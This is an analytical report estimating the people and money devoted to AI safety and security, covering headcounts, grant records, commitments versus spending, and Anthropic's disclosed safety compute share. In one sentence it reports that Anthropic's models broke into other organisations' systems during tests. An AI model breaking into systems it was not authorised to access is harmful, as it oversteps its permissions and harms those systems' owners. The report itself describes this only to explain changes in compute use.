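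Secrecy means that an unknown number of security staff go uncounted. Safety groups usually publish something, but security teams have good reasons to keep quiet, since a detailed account of their defences would help an attacker. An intelligence agency that studied how to steal model weights, or how to protect its own, would be very unlikely to name the staff involved publicly. Chaver can't count people who do such work inside government and don't talk about it.

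The condition about existential risk probably excludes the most people, and its meaning is unclear. It could refer to people's motives for doing the work, the official purpose of their project, or the risks the work reduces. For example, three engineers at an AI company might build a system that prevents any single employee from copying the weights. One joined because she fears that a stolen model could help someone make a biological weapon, another because his manager asked him to, and the third because he likes the pay. Counting by motive would include only the first engineer. Counting by official purpose would include none of them if the company's stated purpose is to protect its trade secrets, and counting by effect would include all three.

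Even an engineer with the right motive may not qualify if her work is routine, such as patching servers. Chaver's conditions are hardest to apply to security staff at frontier companies, yet she calls their jobs "the most direct way" to work on these problems and describes them as focused on urgent, short-term implementation.

Her figures suggest that she left most of those staff out. The row for theft includes only 30 to 40 people across RAND, the SL5 task force, the AI companies and everyone else. The security teams of a few large companies could employ that many people by themselves. Her figure of "40 to 60 FTEs" is therefore closer to the number of people working on protection that the companies don't yet have than to the number guarding frontier models now.

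It is unclear whether the same condition applies to the rest of the table. Chaver attaches it to the total of 120, but describes the people counted in the table only as contributors to relevant projects. The organisations she names outside the shortlist include DARPA (the Pentagon's research agency), the software security company Trail of Bits, "various security startups" and C2PA, a coalition that sets standards for recording where images and videos came from. Few of their staff would say they work on existential risk. If she applied the condition strictly to the shortlist and loosely elsewhere, some of the sevenfold difference comes from the stricter rule rather than a real shortage of people.

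### Organisations outside the AI companies

Most of the work visible to outsiders takes place at a few research groups, non-profits and start-ups. Chaver considers policy research the most mature part of this ecosystem, with several organisations able to take on more people. Those roles require an unusual combination of technical security skills, policy skills and knowledge of catastrophic risk.

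A small team can make a major contribution to AI security. RAND's *Securing AI Model Weights* had six authors, five from RAND and one from the security company Pattern Labs. The team talked to about 30 experts, according to *The AI Security Landscape* (Nevo and Lahav, 2025), and produced 167 recommendations. Chaver says that the report became a voluntary industry standard and that Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind all refer to it in their safety policies. A headcount could include only the six authors, or it could add the experts for a total of about 36.

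The Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), a think tank, had a similar success with location verification, which means checking where a chip is. Chaver credits IAPS with first promoting the idea publicly. The idea later appeared in the Trump administration's AI Action Plan, and Nvidia developed it as a feature. Both examples show that a small team can have a large effect, particularly in work that defines a problem for others to solve. Chaver picked them as successes, however, so they don't prove that every small team has this much influence.

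The SL5 task force is easier to count than most groups because IST publishes the team's names. It lists four senior or technical staff, including IST's chief executive, and two people who lead the teams on network security and machine security.

The same six people wrote the first revision of the *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues, 2026), released in May.

The task force's 50 or so participants include decision-makers at AI companies, national security officials, data centre operators and chip suppliers, who meet in an executive track, as well as engineers and researchers in technical working groups. That is more people than Chaver lists in her row for theft, so she must have counted only some of them. She may have had good reason, because an executive who attends meetings about obstacles to SL5 is doing something useful but isn't doing research. Some of the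 engineers also work for AI companies, so listing them under both the task force and their employer would count them twice.

Businesses do some of the technical work. Irregular is a start-up that develops and sells security technology, and Chaver also mentions Amodo Design, a consultancy that builds prototypes to a client's specification. Their total headcount would be a poor measure of the field's size, because a consultancy's engineers belong in the count only while a client is paying for a relevant project. *Key problems in AI infrastructure* adds the Intelligence Security Lab, which is developing highly secure computing clusters, and small groups working on verifying computation in hardware at RAND, the Future of Life Institute and private companies. On rogue deployments, it cites only one study, which covers ways to counter a rogue AI, the most promising of which would do a great deal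 of collateral damage. One citation is weak evidence of how many people work on the subject, but it is consistent with an estimate of 1 to 5 contributors.

Heron, which advises people on careers in information security, has no obvious place in the table because it helps other people start working on the shortlist, and the table has no row for recruiting or training. Nevo and Lahav would include Heron because they define AI security as the whole intersection of AI and security, and count strategy, advocacy, funding and recruitment as foundational work within the field. A headcount based on their definition would include advisers and grantmakers, and perhaps Chaver.

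### Other estimates and changes since

A brief search found no other headcount of this field from 2025 or 2026. Nevo and Lahav called the field "very nascent" in February 2025 but didn't estimate its size. Coefficient Giving tells applicants that they will join a "very small pool" of qualified people, but this statement comes from the same funder and shortlist as Chaver's estimate, so it isn't independent evidence for that estimate.

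80,000 Hours' *AI security*, a career profile from 2026, also describes the field as small, with organisations that write papers together and sometimes share offices. It gives no headcount, and its acknowledgements thank Chaver, but it names employers, which helps in checking individual rows of her estimate. For AI control, it suggests Redwood Research, Palisade Research, the UK's AISI, a lab at Oxford and a company called Watcher, and adds that several frontier companies have dedicated positions. If Chaver's 5 to 15 contributors to using untrusted AI all worked at the five named organisations, each would have an average of one to three, leaving none at the frontier companies. 80,000 Hours may be including machine learning work on control that she excludes. Otherwise, her figure was too low when she made it or has become too low since.

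The rows outside the shortlist have probably changed the most. In April 2026 Anthropic delayed the general release of its model Mythos because it could find and exploit software vulnerabilities, and began working with a few partners to scan critical infrastructure and fix bugs. According to 80,000 Hours, the Firefox team fixed more security bugs in its first month with Mythos than in the whole previous year. Engineers who do this work belong in the critical infrastructure row, but Chaver's estimate of 150 to 200 people for that row was made before these events. She had already expected this group of problems to attract more money from the American government and an OpenAI resilience fund.

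So few people work on the shortlist that one programme could noticeably change the total. Coefficient Giving plans to support its first Navigators cohort for six months to two years, and hopes that some members will launch projects needing $10 million or more. If the cohort had ten people, all working full time on the shortlist, they would add 17% to 25% to Chaver's estimate of 40 to 60 FTEs, not counting anyone they hired.

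## Estimating spending from grant records

Grant records can be used to measure the field without guessing how people divide their time. Many philanthropic funders publish how much they give and to whom, so a researcher can list the funders, pick out their AI safety grants, and add up the amounts for each year. The total covers grants from foundations, governments and pooled industry funds, but not what AI companies pay their own alignment and security staff, which may well be more.

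The raw sum then needs correcting. Funders give to other funders, so the same money can be counted twice. If a foundation gives $1 million to a fund that passes it on to a laboratory, the records show $2 million in grants for $1 million of research. Multi-year awards usually appear in full in their first year, and some grants reach the public record months late or never.

These corrections can remove an apparent trend. *Historical EA funding data* (Jacco, 2025) adds up grants from funders linked to effective altruism, a movement that has paid for much of AI safety research. Jacco removed overlaps between two large funders by hand, because an earlier analysis had dropped entire grants when only part of the money overlapped. His first totals appeared to show a steady decline since 2022. Readers then sent him more sources, and one suggested that Open Philanthropy's database might be missing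 as much as half of its 2025 grants for global catastrophic risks, the category that includes AI. The decline disappeared when estimates for the missing grants were included.

Late entries also cause problems for automatic tools. A reader of *EA Grants Database*, a website that pools funders' published records, found no Coefficient Giving grants after September, although the funder's own pages listed newer ones. The site's author fixed the problem, but anyone who had downloaded the data a week earlier would have seen an apparent sudden fall in funding.

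One of Jacco's readers proposed adding up the recipients' income instead, which would include money from funders nobody had thought to list. Jacco had looked into this and found the data much harder to get than he expected.

### The early totals

*Changes in funding in the AI safety field* puts spending at $1.75 million in 2014, $3.28 million in 2015 and $6.56 million in 2016, with a forecast of $10.5 million for 2017. The 2014 figure covers almost the whole field, because two organisations did nearly all the work. By 2016, more than 50 organisations had some kind of AI safety programme.

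The review tries to count money in the year researchers spent it. The Future of Life Institute awarded a large round of grants in 2015, but the review assumes that the recipients spent none of the money that year, 37% in 2016, 31% in 2017 and the rest later. Counting the grants when they were awarded would have put the whole round in 2015 and made spending in 2016 look much lower.

The review also had to guess what companies spent, and used $300,000 per researcher, including overheads and computing. It estimated that a researcher who left a poorly paid non-profit job for OpenAI could cost roughly ten times as much as before. Several researchers made moves like this in 2016, so some of the growth in spending came from the same people doing similar work for more money.

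By 2024 the field had far more funders. A tally of published grants, updated in January 2025, gives $111.2 million for the year. Open Philanthropy accounts for $63.6 million of this, or 57%. The next largest entries are $13.2 million from the Survival and Flourishing Fund (SFF), whose main donor is the investor Jaan Tallinn; $10 million from the US National Science Foundation; and $9.9 million in grants from OpenAI to outside researchers.

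Even this short list contains some double counting. The National Science Foundation's programme was worth $20 million over two years, but $5 million came from Open Philanthropy. If the money was spread evenly over the two years, about $2.5 million of the 2024 total is counted twice. This error is small, and the missing grants affect the total much more.

### Coefficient Giving's own figures

Coefficient Giving's *We're Urgently Scaling Our Work on AI and Biosecurity*, a September 2026 post by its president, Emily Oehlsen, gives the funder's own totals for technical AI safety, security and fieldbuilding (recruiting and training people for the field). Coefficient Giving committed $168 million in 2024 and $351 million in 2025, and expected to commit over $1 billion in 2026. It committed $352 million in August 2026 alone, slightly more than in all of 2025.

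The figure for 2024 is 2.6 times the $63.6 million in the outside tally for the same funder and year. Part of the gap must come from grants missing from the public database in January 2025. Another part comes from definitions, since the tally covers research on risks from advanced AI, while Oehlsen's total includes training programmes and security. Nobody has published enough detail to separate the two. A careful count of public records came to less than half of what the largest funder now reports, so it would be unwise to treat such counts as accurate to within 10% or 20%.

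Monthly figures are even less reliable as a guide to the year. Twelve months like August would come to $4.2 billion, over four times the minimum Coefficient Giving has stated for 2026. The totals depend heavily on a few very large awards. Most of the grants above $20 million that Coefficient Giving has ever made for global catastrophic risks date from 2026. Its largest AI safety grant, $160 million for a new alignment non-profit called Resolution, probably isn't in the August figure, because Pirate Wires' *Resolution Lands $160M Commitment* (2026) reported the announcement in early July.

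Oehlsen also does not say whether her $1 billion figure includes money from donors other than Good Ventures, Coefficient Giving's main funding partner. In a May 2026 recruitment appeal, Coefficient Giving said it expected to move about $1 billion for AI from Good Ventures and more from dozens of other donors it advises. If Oehlsen's figure includes those other donors, adding their own announcements to it would count their money twice.

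Headcount will probably rise more slowly than grants, because a group can spend a larger budget on chips and on keeping its best people without adding researchers. Oehlsen writes that Coefficient Giving encourages its strongest grantees to budget for more computing power and higher salaries.

### How much of it goes to security?

None of these annual totals shows how much went to frontier AI security, but the funder's public database allows a rough estimate. Open Philanthropy's *Potential Risks from Advanced AI* lists each grant's title, recipient and amount. In a small sample of 25 consecutive entries from around the start of 2025, one has no amount and the other 24 total $27.9 million.

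Chaver's list of security problems helps to sort the grants. No grant title in the sample describes work on protecting model weights, code or hardware from theft. One $615,000 grant is for zero-knowledge proofs, which would let a company prove a claim to an auditor without revealing its model. This grant arguably belongs under verification. Two others, for export controls on AI chips and a red-teaming bootcamp, qualify only under a looser definition of security.

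| What counts as security | Grants | Total | Share of the sample |
|---|---|---|---|
| Direct protection of weights, code and hardware | 0 | $0 | 0% |
| The above, plus proofs for AI audits | 1 | $615,000 | 2.2% |
| The above, plus chip export controls | 2 | $856,000 | 3.1% |
| The above, plus the red-teaming bootcamp | 3 | $956,000 | 3.4% |

The sample also contains eight grants for AI policy work or advocacy, worth $14.1 million, and Oehlsen doesn't mention policy in the totals. Without those eight, the sample shrinks to $13.8 million and the share for audit proofs rises from 2.2% to 4.4%. Applying those shares to the $351 million for 2025 gives about $8 million and $16 million.

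Those numbers rest on a single grant, and one more could change them substantially. Open Philanthropy's *Pattern Labs — Technological Risk Mitigation* (2024) records a February 2024 grant of $6.8 million over two years to the security company Pattern Labs for software and analysis on the security risks of advanced technologies. A grant of that size in the sample would have raised security's share from 2% to 21%. The database lists this grant under global catastrophic risks instead of AI, so a search of only the AI category would miss it.

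A larger sample would help with chance, but the counter would still have to decide what each grant was for. Several other awards show how hard this is:

| Recipient | Amount | Purpose | Frontier AI security? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pattern Labs | $6.8 million | Software and analysis on security risks | Yes, at least in part |
| Effective Altruism Israel | $139,228 | Developing information security talent | Probably |
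| OpenMined Foundation | $10.9 million | Secure enclaves for evaluating frontier models | Borderline |
| RAND | $6 million | Spent at its president's discretion | Unknown share |
| Wavefront Security | $206,464 | Cybersecurity for charities | No |

The first two come to $6.9 million. The OpenMined grant, which Good Ventures lists as lasting two years, raises this to $17.9 million. The grant pays for evaluations, but the secure enclaves involved, which are isolated parts of a processor that shield data even from the machine's owner, could also protect model weights. Open Philanthropy's *RAND Corporation — Technology and Security Policy Center* says that RAND's president gave the $6 million to a centre that works on both technology and security policy. Including all $6 million would bring the total to $23.9 million, more than three times the strict figure of $6.9 million.

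Searching grant titles for the word "security" would be less accurate than reading them. The search would correctly find Open Philanthropy's *Effective Altruism Israel — Information Security Talent Development*, the smallest of the five, but it would miss Pattern Labs and include Open Philanthropy's *Wavefront Security — Cybersecurity Services*, which has nothing to do with protecting AI systems.

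People with security projects also apply through several programmes. In a call for technical safety research, Coefficient Giving expresses more interest in accidental misbehaviour than in deliberate attacks. Chaver sent people with substantial security projects to the AI governance call instead. The capacity-building call described in My Research Connect's *Coefficient Giving Navigating Transformative AI Fund* covers information security alongside alignment, governance and economics. Counting only technical research grants would therefore undercount security more than alignment.

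The public records are consistent with security receiving about 2% to 20% of the 2025 commitments, or roughly $7 million to $70 million. The lower half of that range seems more likely because large security grants are hard to find. Coefficient Giving could settle the question by publishing the split.

### Adding the other funders

A digest of AI safety funders from mid-2026 sets Coefficient Giving beside the rest of the field. Many of its figures are estimates from public announcements:

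| Funder | Given in 2025 ($ million) | Expected in 2026 ($ million) |
|---|---|---|
| Coefficient Giving | 400 | 1,000 |
| Longview Philanthropy, which advises large donors | 60 | 350 |
| OpenAI Foundation, a non-profit that owns part of OpenAI | 0 | 250 |
| Macroscopic, a Swiss non-profit | 30 | 100 |
| SFF | 35 | 30 |
| Lightcone Commons, a new grant programme | 0 | 20 |
| Schmidt Sciences | 10 | 20 |
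| Four smaller funds, using rough yearly figures | 19 | 23 |
| Total | 554 | 1,793 |

The digest puts Coefficient Giving's 2025 spending at $400 million, while Oehlsen puts it at $351 million. The digest's figure is the sum of public grants from two Coefficient Giving funds, one for AI and one for opportunities across global catastrophic risks. These funds cover policy work, which Oehlsen's categories don't mention, and the second may include grants unrelated to AI. The digest leaves out unpublished grants, which Oehlsen's total presumably includes. The two figures are fairly close partly because these differences offset each other.

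SFF's entry is too high for AI alone. *SFF 2025 funding by cause area* assigns each of the 89 organisations that SFF recommended for funding that year to one or two causes, based on the organisations' websites. About $29 million of the $34 million (86%) went to AI. Assigning whole organisations to causes is crude, but it is better than counting every SFF grant as AI safety.

The forecasts for 2026 are much less certain than the figures for 2025. Longview's running total rose from $89 million at the end of 2025 to $266 million by June, and the digest doubles the increase to get $350 million for the year. This estimate would be far too high if much of the increase came from one large grant in the spring, and it could be too low if Longview gives more in the autumn. The forecast for the OpenAI Foundation is an extrapolation from $130 million in grants and a plan to give away $1 billion across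 all its causes.

Some rows also count the same money twice. Coefficient Giving funds BlueDot Impact, a training organisation that has started making its own grants, and the AI Safety Tactical Opportunities Fund gives some of its money through Manifund, an online grant platform. The digest's author thinks these overlaps make little difference to the total. This is true for the small funds, because Lightcone Commons and the four smallest funds expect to give only $43 million between them in 2026. Even if all of it came from other rows, the total would fall by just 2.4%.

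Donors who take advice from more than one organisation could cause a larger overlap. Coefficient Giving's *AI Safety and Security Need More Funders* (2025) offers to connect donors with pooled funds, including Longview's. If both organisations take credit for directing the same gift, it could appear in the two largest rows. How often this happens isn't public.

Recipients' announcements increase the risk of double counting. The research non-profit FAR.AI received over $30 million in commitments in 2025, according to *FAR.AI Secures Over $30 Million in Multi-Funder Support* (2026), from supporters including Coefficient Giving, Schmidt Sciences, SFF and the AI Safety Fund, a pool set up by AI companies. The first three already have rows in the table. Tallinn, who pays for most of SFF's grants, also appears on Granted AI's list of contributors to the AI Safety Fund. A gift from him could therefore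 be counted under his own name, under the fund and under FAR.AI. Recording each dollar only once, ideally where it reaches the organisation that does the research, would avoid this.

### Government and industry pools

Public money is hard to separate from private money because governments and companies now fund the same programmes. The UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI) runs the Alignment Project, which started in July 2025 with over £15 million. Its partners include Anthropic, Amazon Web Services, Schmidt Sciences and the Canadian AI safety institute. UK AISI's *Funding 60 projects to advance AI alignment research* reports that the total rose to £27 million when OpenAI, Microsoft and others joined.

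OpenAI contributed £5.6 million of this. OpenAI's *Advancing independent research on AI alignment* gives the same contribution as $7.5 million, and a counter working from press releases could easily add it to the £27 million. Doing so would inflate the programme by 21%. At the exchange rate that these two figures imply, the whole Alignment Project is worth about $36 million. (Resolution, whose founders include people from the institute's alignment team, puts it at £30 million.)

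UK AISI doesn't say how much of the £27 million comes from taxpayers, so the full amount can't be counted as government funding. Two of the partners, Schmidt Sciences and the AI Safety Tactical Opportunities Fund, also appear in the digest of funders. The money supports alignment research in fields from learning theory to economics, so it adds little to any estimate of security spending.

The Frontier Model Forum, an association of six large AI companies, has allocated "more than $10 million" to AI security research and evaluations, according to congressional testimony by its executive director, Chris Meserole (*The AI Security Landscape*, 2026). That total covers almost three years of work, so the average is probably between $3 million and $4 million a year.

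Meserole does not say how much went to research and how much to evaluations. The amount is also close to the $10 million that the forum announced in October 2023 for the AI Safety Fund, which was meant mainly for red-teaming and tests of what models can do. The two may be largely the same money, in which case little of it may have gone to protecting weights. Philanthropists also pay into the AI Safety Fund, so some of the $10 million could already be in their totals. Adding all of it to frontier AI security spending would be a mistake.

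### From commitments to spending

Nearly all the recent figures are commitments rather than money spent, and the largest new grants are big enough for the difference to matter. Coefficient Giving's grantmakers recommended more than $70 million over two years for Redwood Research, which works on AI control, and $68 million over three years for Epoch AI. With Resolution's $160 million, the three awards total at least $298 million.

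Resolution's *Announcing our $160M grant from Coefficient Giving* divides the grant into a base of $108 million and a further $52 million that depends on successful hiring and the need for computing power. Resolution hasn't said how long the money should last. The table below assumes that it will last three years, that all three grants start in July 2026, and that each recipient spends at a steady rate.

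| $ million | 2026 | 2027 | 2028 | 2029 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Redwood Research | 17.5 | 35 | 17.5 | 0 |
| Epoch AI | 11.3 | 22.7 | 22.7 | 11.3 |
| Resolution, base only | 18 | 36 | 36 | 18 |
| Total spending | 46.8 | 93.7 | 76.2 | 29.3 |
| Resolution's conditional money, if paid | 8.7 | 17.3 | 17.3 | 8.7 |
| Commitments, as the funder would report them | 298 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Spending in 2026 is about $47 million under these assumptions, less than a sixth of the commitments. It peaks in 2027, at only $111 million even with the conditional money included. The real figure for 2026 is probably lower, because Resolution started in June and first has to hire people.

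A funder's annual grant total can triple without a similar rise in research spending. If the funder makes no new grants in a year, the total drops to zero, even if its grantees spend more that year than in any other.

Comparing grant totals can also understate growth when the grants cover different lengths of time. Coefficient Giving describes the Epoch award as more than double its support over the previous four years, so that earlier support was less than $34 million, or under $8.5 million a year. The new award is $22.7 million a year, so Epoch's annual support has grown at least 2.7 times.

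Resolution's base also includes a small budget for grants to other groups. Anyone who also counts those groups' income will need to subtract this budget from Resolution's total to avoid counting the same alignment spending twice.

Committed money can also go unspent. The FTX Future Fund gave an estimated $32 million to AI safety projects between February and August 2022. Its parent company went bankrupt that November, and many recipients of later donations had to return the money. This is a reason to record what recipients spent once their accounts become available, even though the same should not be expected of today's large funders.

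### Is climate philanthropy 20 times larger?

We can use grant records to check a claim people make when arguing that AI safety needs more money. Coefficient Giving wrote in October 2025 that philanthropic funding for reducing climate risk was about $9 billion to $15 billion in 2023, which it estimated was about 20 times the philanthropic funding for AI safety and security in 2024. That implies $450 million to $750 million for AI safety and security.

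The published figures for 2024 are far below that. The January 2025 tally came to $111 million. Replacing its entry for Open Philanthropy with the $168 million that Coefficient Giving now reports raises the total to $216 million. Longview directed over $60 million in 2025 and said this was more than twice its 2024 figure, so it might add close to $30 million. The total is then at most about $245 million, even though it includes some government and company money. On that basis, climate philanthropy was roughly 37 to 61 times larger, and AI safety received less money than the comparison implied.

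Policy grants might explain most of the gap. They made up half the money in the early 2025 sample, but they aren't included in the categories behind the $168 million. If Coefficient Giving spent as much on AI policy in 2024 as on the rest of its AI work, its total would be $336 million and the field's would be about $414 million, just below the bottom of the implied range. The "20 times" figure is therefore plausible if AI safety and security includes policy and some private donors are added, but it doesn't describe funding for technical research.

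The ratio has also changed quickly. The same climate figures are 16 to 27 times the digest's $554 million for 2025, but only 5 to 8 times its $1.8 billion forecast for 2026. The 2026 comparison assumes that climate giving has stayed at its 2023 level and that all the forecast grants are made.

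## What AI companies disclose about alignment staff and compute

Grant totals exclude what AI companies spend on their own alignment research, and the headcounts are of little help in estimating it. McAleese had to guess how many safety researchers the companies employ, because companies don't usually list their staff by function. Even the companies themselves would find some employees hard to classify. For example, an engineer who maintains the software for running experiments might help an interpretability team one week and a team training a more capable model the next.

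Even an accurate headcount would leave out spending on computing power, or compute. In September 2026, the Indian Express reported that Anthropic's draft share prospectus listed operating expenses of $12.65 billion for 2025, of which $7.33 billion (58%) went on compute and infrastructure. Much of the compute served customers or trained new models, so the same ratio may not hold for an alignment team. But a team of ten that trains hundreds of small models to compare safety methods could cost several times as much as a team of ten that works mainly on theory.

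### Anthropic's compute shares

The most useful figures so far come from Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*, a post of 17 September 2026. Anthropic looked at one week, 13 to 20 July. About 6% of the compute it used for AI research and development (R&D) that week went to safety, as did about 12% of the compute for AI-driven R&D, according to Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?*

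Infobae's *Anthropic propone tres mediciones para comprender el ritmo de desarrollo* (2026) gives alignment, interpretability and evaluations as examples of safety, so the 6% is closer to a figure for technical AI safety than for alignment, whose share must be smaller. Protecting model weights isn't among the examples, so the figure may not cover it.

Some work makes a model both safer and more capable, as training it to follow complicated instructions more faithfully could. Soni reported for Reuters, in *Anthropic says Claude now leads a quarter of work*, that when compute advanced safety and capability equally, Anthropic counted it as capability work and called its figures conservative for this reason. The true safety share could therefore be higher, but outsiders can't correct for this without knowing how much work was counted this way.

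The two percentages have different denominators. The 6% is a share of all compute used for AI R&D, which leaves out the chips that answer customers' requests. The 12% is a share of the compute that AI agents directed while doing R&D tasks. If this agent-directed compute is part of the R&D total, as the descriptions suggest, the two percentages can't be added together. They do, however, put a limit on how much of the R&D compute was AI-driven. Let *a* be the AI-driven part and *s* the share of the remaining R&D compute that went to safety. Then

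0.12*a* + *s*(1 − *a*) = 0.06

| AI-driven part of R&D compute (*a*) | Safety's share of the rest (*s*) |
|---|---|
| 10% | 5.3% |
| 25% | 4.0% |
| 40% | 2.0% |
| 50% | 0% |

The AI-driven part can't have been much more than half, because safety's share of the rest would then be negative. Anthropic also reported that its model Claude "leads" 26% of its R&D work. That figure isn't a reliable value for *a*, because it is a share of the work, measured in August from internal records, and a task that takes up much of a team's time may need very little compute.

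It is unclear from Anthropic's post why safety's share is twice as high in AI-driven research. Safety experiments may be easier to hand over to agents. Or a few very large human-directed training runs might make up most of the other compute, in which case the 12% would be a better guide than the 6% to how Anthropic divides its everyday research.

### What one week can show

A single week is a poor basis for an annual figure because large training runs start and stop. Suppose a company uses 100 units of R&D compute a week, with 6 for safety and 40 for one training run. If the run ends and its chips sit idle for a week, safety's share rises from 6% to 10% (6 of 60 units), even though safety work uses the same amount of compute. A round of safety evaluations before a release could also raise the share for a week or two.

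Anthropic has made changes of this kind. After its models broke into other organisations' systems during tests this year, it suspended some cybersecurity tests and higher-risk training exercises. It also delayed the initial training of an advanced new model by more than a month to improve protection against theft, according to The Indian Express. Delaying a training run tends to raise safety's share by freeing compute, but suspending tests could lower it if the company had counted them as safety work.

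Anthropic plans to publish these measurements regularly. Even a year of weekly figures in the same format would be far more informative than the July snapshot. The percentages are self-reported for now, but Anthropic says it will give independent evaluators access to its internal systems and data, and that the evaluators will monitor metrics such as these.

Anthropic's case for reporting compute is that it is "among the most verifiable inputs" to AI research, as quoted in *Anthropic details practical metrics to help monitor the speed of AI development* (Wheatley, 2026). An auditor can check how many hours a chip ran much more easily than they can measure a researcher's attention. They must still use judgement to decide whether the chip was running a safety experiment.

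Compute is also an imperfect measure of investment in safety. Anthropic acknowledged, in remarks reported by Business Today's *Anthropic says Claude now leads 26% of its AI R&D work*, that some of the research relies more on human expertise. Safety research also usually needs less compute than training a frontier model. The 6% therefore doesn't measure Anthropic's level of effort, and the share of its researchers working on safety could be considerably larger.

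### Headcount in the share prospectus

Anthropic confidentially submitted a draft stock market filing in June 2026, which Reuters reviewed in September. According to The Indian Express, Anthropic did not disclose in the draft how much it had spent on safety research. It told investors that the returns on this spending were unclear, and that safety research competed with model development for limited compute, money and skilled researchers.

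Anthropic published its prospectus on 26 October. Its workforce had grown from about 940 at the end of 2024 to 5,300 on 30 September 2026, according to International Business Times' *Anthropic's Potential $1.5T IPO Could Turn Early Employees Into Centi-Millionaires*. These totals cover the whole company, including sales staff and lawyers, but they help in judging McAleese's figure of 40 safety researchers at Anthropic in September 2025.

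That comparison requires Anthropic's headcount at the time, which can be estimated from its revenue. Mint's *Anthropic's IPO prospectus by the head-spinning numbers* reports revenue of $33 billion for the first nine months of 2026, up 1,206% on the year before, which implies about $2.5 billion for the same months of 2025. The last quarter of 2024 added at most $0.4 billion, roughly the revenue for all of 2024, so revenue for the 12 months to September 2025 was about $2.5 billion to $2.9 billion. Revenue per employee over that period was $1.4 million, which gives a workforce of roughly 1,800 to 2,100 in September 2025. McAleese's 40 would have been about 2% of it.

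The table uses 2,000 employees for 2025 and shows how many safety staff different percentages would imply.

| Safety staff as a share of all employees | September 2025 | September 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| 2% | 40 | 106 |
| 5% | 100 | 265 |
| 10% | 200 | 530 |

All three percentages seem possible for a company that says it puts safety first. At 10%, Anthropic alone would now employ almost as many safety researchers as the 604 McAleese counted in the whole field a year earlier. Even if the percentage stayed at 2%, the company would have added 66 people in a year, more than he listed for the UK's AI Security Institute. A count of company staff can therefore go out of date within months.

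Multiplying 5,300 employees by the 6% compute share gives 318 safety researchers, but this estimate is very unreliable because it contains two opposing errors that we can't assume cancel out. Many employees don't work on R&D, which pushes the estimate too high. Safety researchers also probably use less compute each than people who train frontier models, which pushes it too low.

AI agents complicate the headcount further. In August about 30,000 of them were doing research and engineering at any one time on Anthropic's most-used internal platform, nearly six for every employee. The company also claims that its average engineer contributed 45 times as much code per day in the third quarter of 2026 as in 2024. Code is a bad measure of research progress, and much of it may have nothing to do with safety. Still, if agents do even part of what junior researchers used to do, an FTE in 2026 stands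 for more work than an FTE in 2024, and the growth in headcount understates the growth in research. (Taking 12% of the 30,000 to get 3,600 "safety agents" would be wrong, since the 12% is a share of compute and some agents use far more of it than others.)

### Turning a share into dollars

In the first half of 2026 Anthropic reported $8.95 billion in compute and infrastructure expenses, up from $2.33 billion a year earlier, according to The Indian Express. Multiplying this by 6% gives $537 million, which is too simple, because the 6% applies only to R&D and the $8.95 billion also pays for serving customers. A better estimate needs a guess at how much of the compute was for R&D. With a guess of one half, the sum is

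$8.95 billion × 0.5 × 0.06 ≈ $270 million

for six months. This result depends on several assumptions:

- The week in July was typical of January to June, although it fell outside that period.
- R&D used half of the compute.
- A dollar of the expense bought as much compute for research as for customers, even though the two may run on different chips under different contracts.
- The infrastructure part of the expense was small, or divided between research and customers in the same way as the compute.
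- Anthropic sorted its projects correctly into safety and capability work.

The second assumption is probably the weakest. Anthropic's revenue grew 14-fold between the first half of 2025 and the first half of 2026, while its compute expenses grew less than fourfold. Customers therefore probably use a larger share of its compute than a year ago, though price changes and more efficient models could explain some of the difference.

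The next table varies the R&D share from 25% to 75%. It also replaces the 6% with 3% and 12%, to allow for an unusual week and for safety work that Anthropic counted as capability. Amounts are in millions of dollars over six months, rounded to two significant figures.

| R&D part of compute expenses | 3% to safety | 6% to safety | 12% to safety |
|---|---|---|---|
| 25% | 67 | 130 | 270 |
| 50% | 130 | 270 | 540 |
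| 75% | 200 | 400 | 810 |

The highest value is 12 times the lowest, even though none of the inputs is extreme, so the calculation gives an order of magnitude at best. Anthropic probably spent in the low hundreds of millions of dollars on safety compute in half a year. Quoting "$270 million" without the range would overstate its precision. According to Sacra, Anthropic amended its filing on 2 November to add accounts up to 30 September. These cover the quarter that contains the sampled week, so the estimate could improve soon.

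Even without salaries, a mid-range estimate of one company's spending on safety compute over six months is about three-quarters of the $351 million that Coefficient Giving committed in all of 2025. A total that covers only grants could therefore miss half or more of the field's spending, but confirming this would require similar figures from other companies.

An accounting expense may also understate what safety compute costs the company, because it leaves out any revenue Anthropic could have earned by selling the same chip hours to customers. In the draft prospectus, Anthropic predicted that demand for advanced AI would be limited "principally by the availability of compute".

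### Other companies and comparable figures

Anthropic's figures do not justify applying 6% to its rivals. Anthropic has built its reputation on safety and may spend an unusually large share on it, and another company could distinguish safety work from capability work differently.

In November 2026, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, published the company's internal measurements of perplexity, which measures how badly a model predicts text. According to *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, in the Substack newsletter thezvi, Pachocki wants developers to use perplexity to compare their models and to inform shared safety standards. Perplexity helps to show how fast models are improving, but it does not show how many people or chips are used to make them safe.

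A proposal from the same month would make compute figures easier to compare. Dean and Larsen (2026), in *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, want each company to log every job it runs on its chips, with details such as the job's owner and the type of chip. The company would convert the hours on different chips into a common unit, sort the jobs into capabilities work and everything else, and publish the totals, perhaps every two weeks. It would also describe about 30 randomly chosen non-capabilities projects, and an outside auditor would check the results. These descriptions would be especially useful to anyone counting alignment work, who could judge whether the sampled projects qualified.

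Dean and Larsen illustrate the report with an invented company that uses 64% of its compute for capabilities R&D, 4% for other R&D, and most of the rest to serve customers. That 4% of all compute is 5.9% of R&D compute, almost the same as Anthropic's figure. A company could therefore appear to cut safety compute by a third just by reporting it as a share of all compute instead of R&D compute.

They aim to verify a slowdown in AI development, which requires less precision than measuring safety work. They believe thorough auditing could limit the error to about 6%. That is accurate enough to confirm the cut in their example, in which a hypothetical company reduces capabilities work from two-thirds of its compute to a fifth. But if the error is 6% of total compute, it is larger than the company's entire budget for non-capabilities R&D.

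The definitions are also better suited to a slowdown. Dean and Larsen would count any work with a positive effect on capabilities as capabilities work, even if it also improved safety. This is stricter than Anthropic's rule as Soni describes it, which assigns only evenly balanced work to capabilities. Applying the stricter definition to the July data could therefore only lower the 6% or leave it unchanged. In *How should we define "capabilities activities" for the purpose of pacing?*, Westover and Sheffield (2026) would also rather label harmless work as capabilities than miss capabilities work, and they treat activities that need little compute as negligible.

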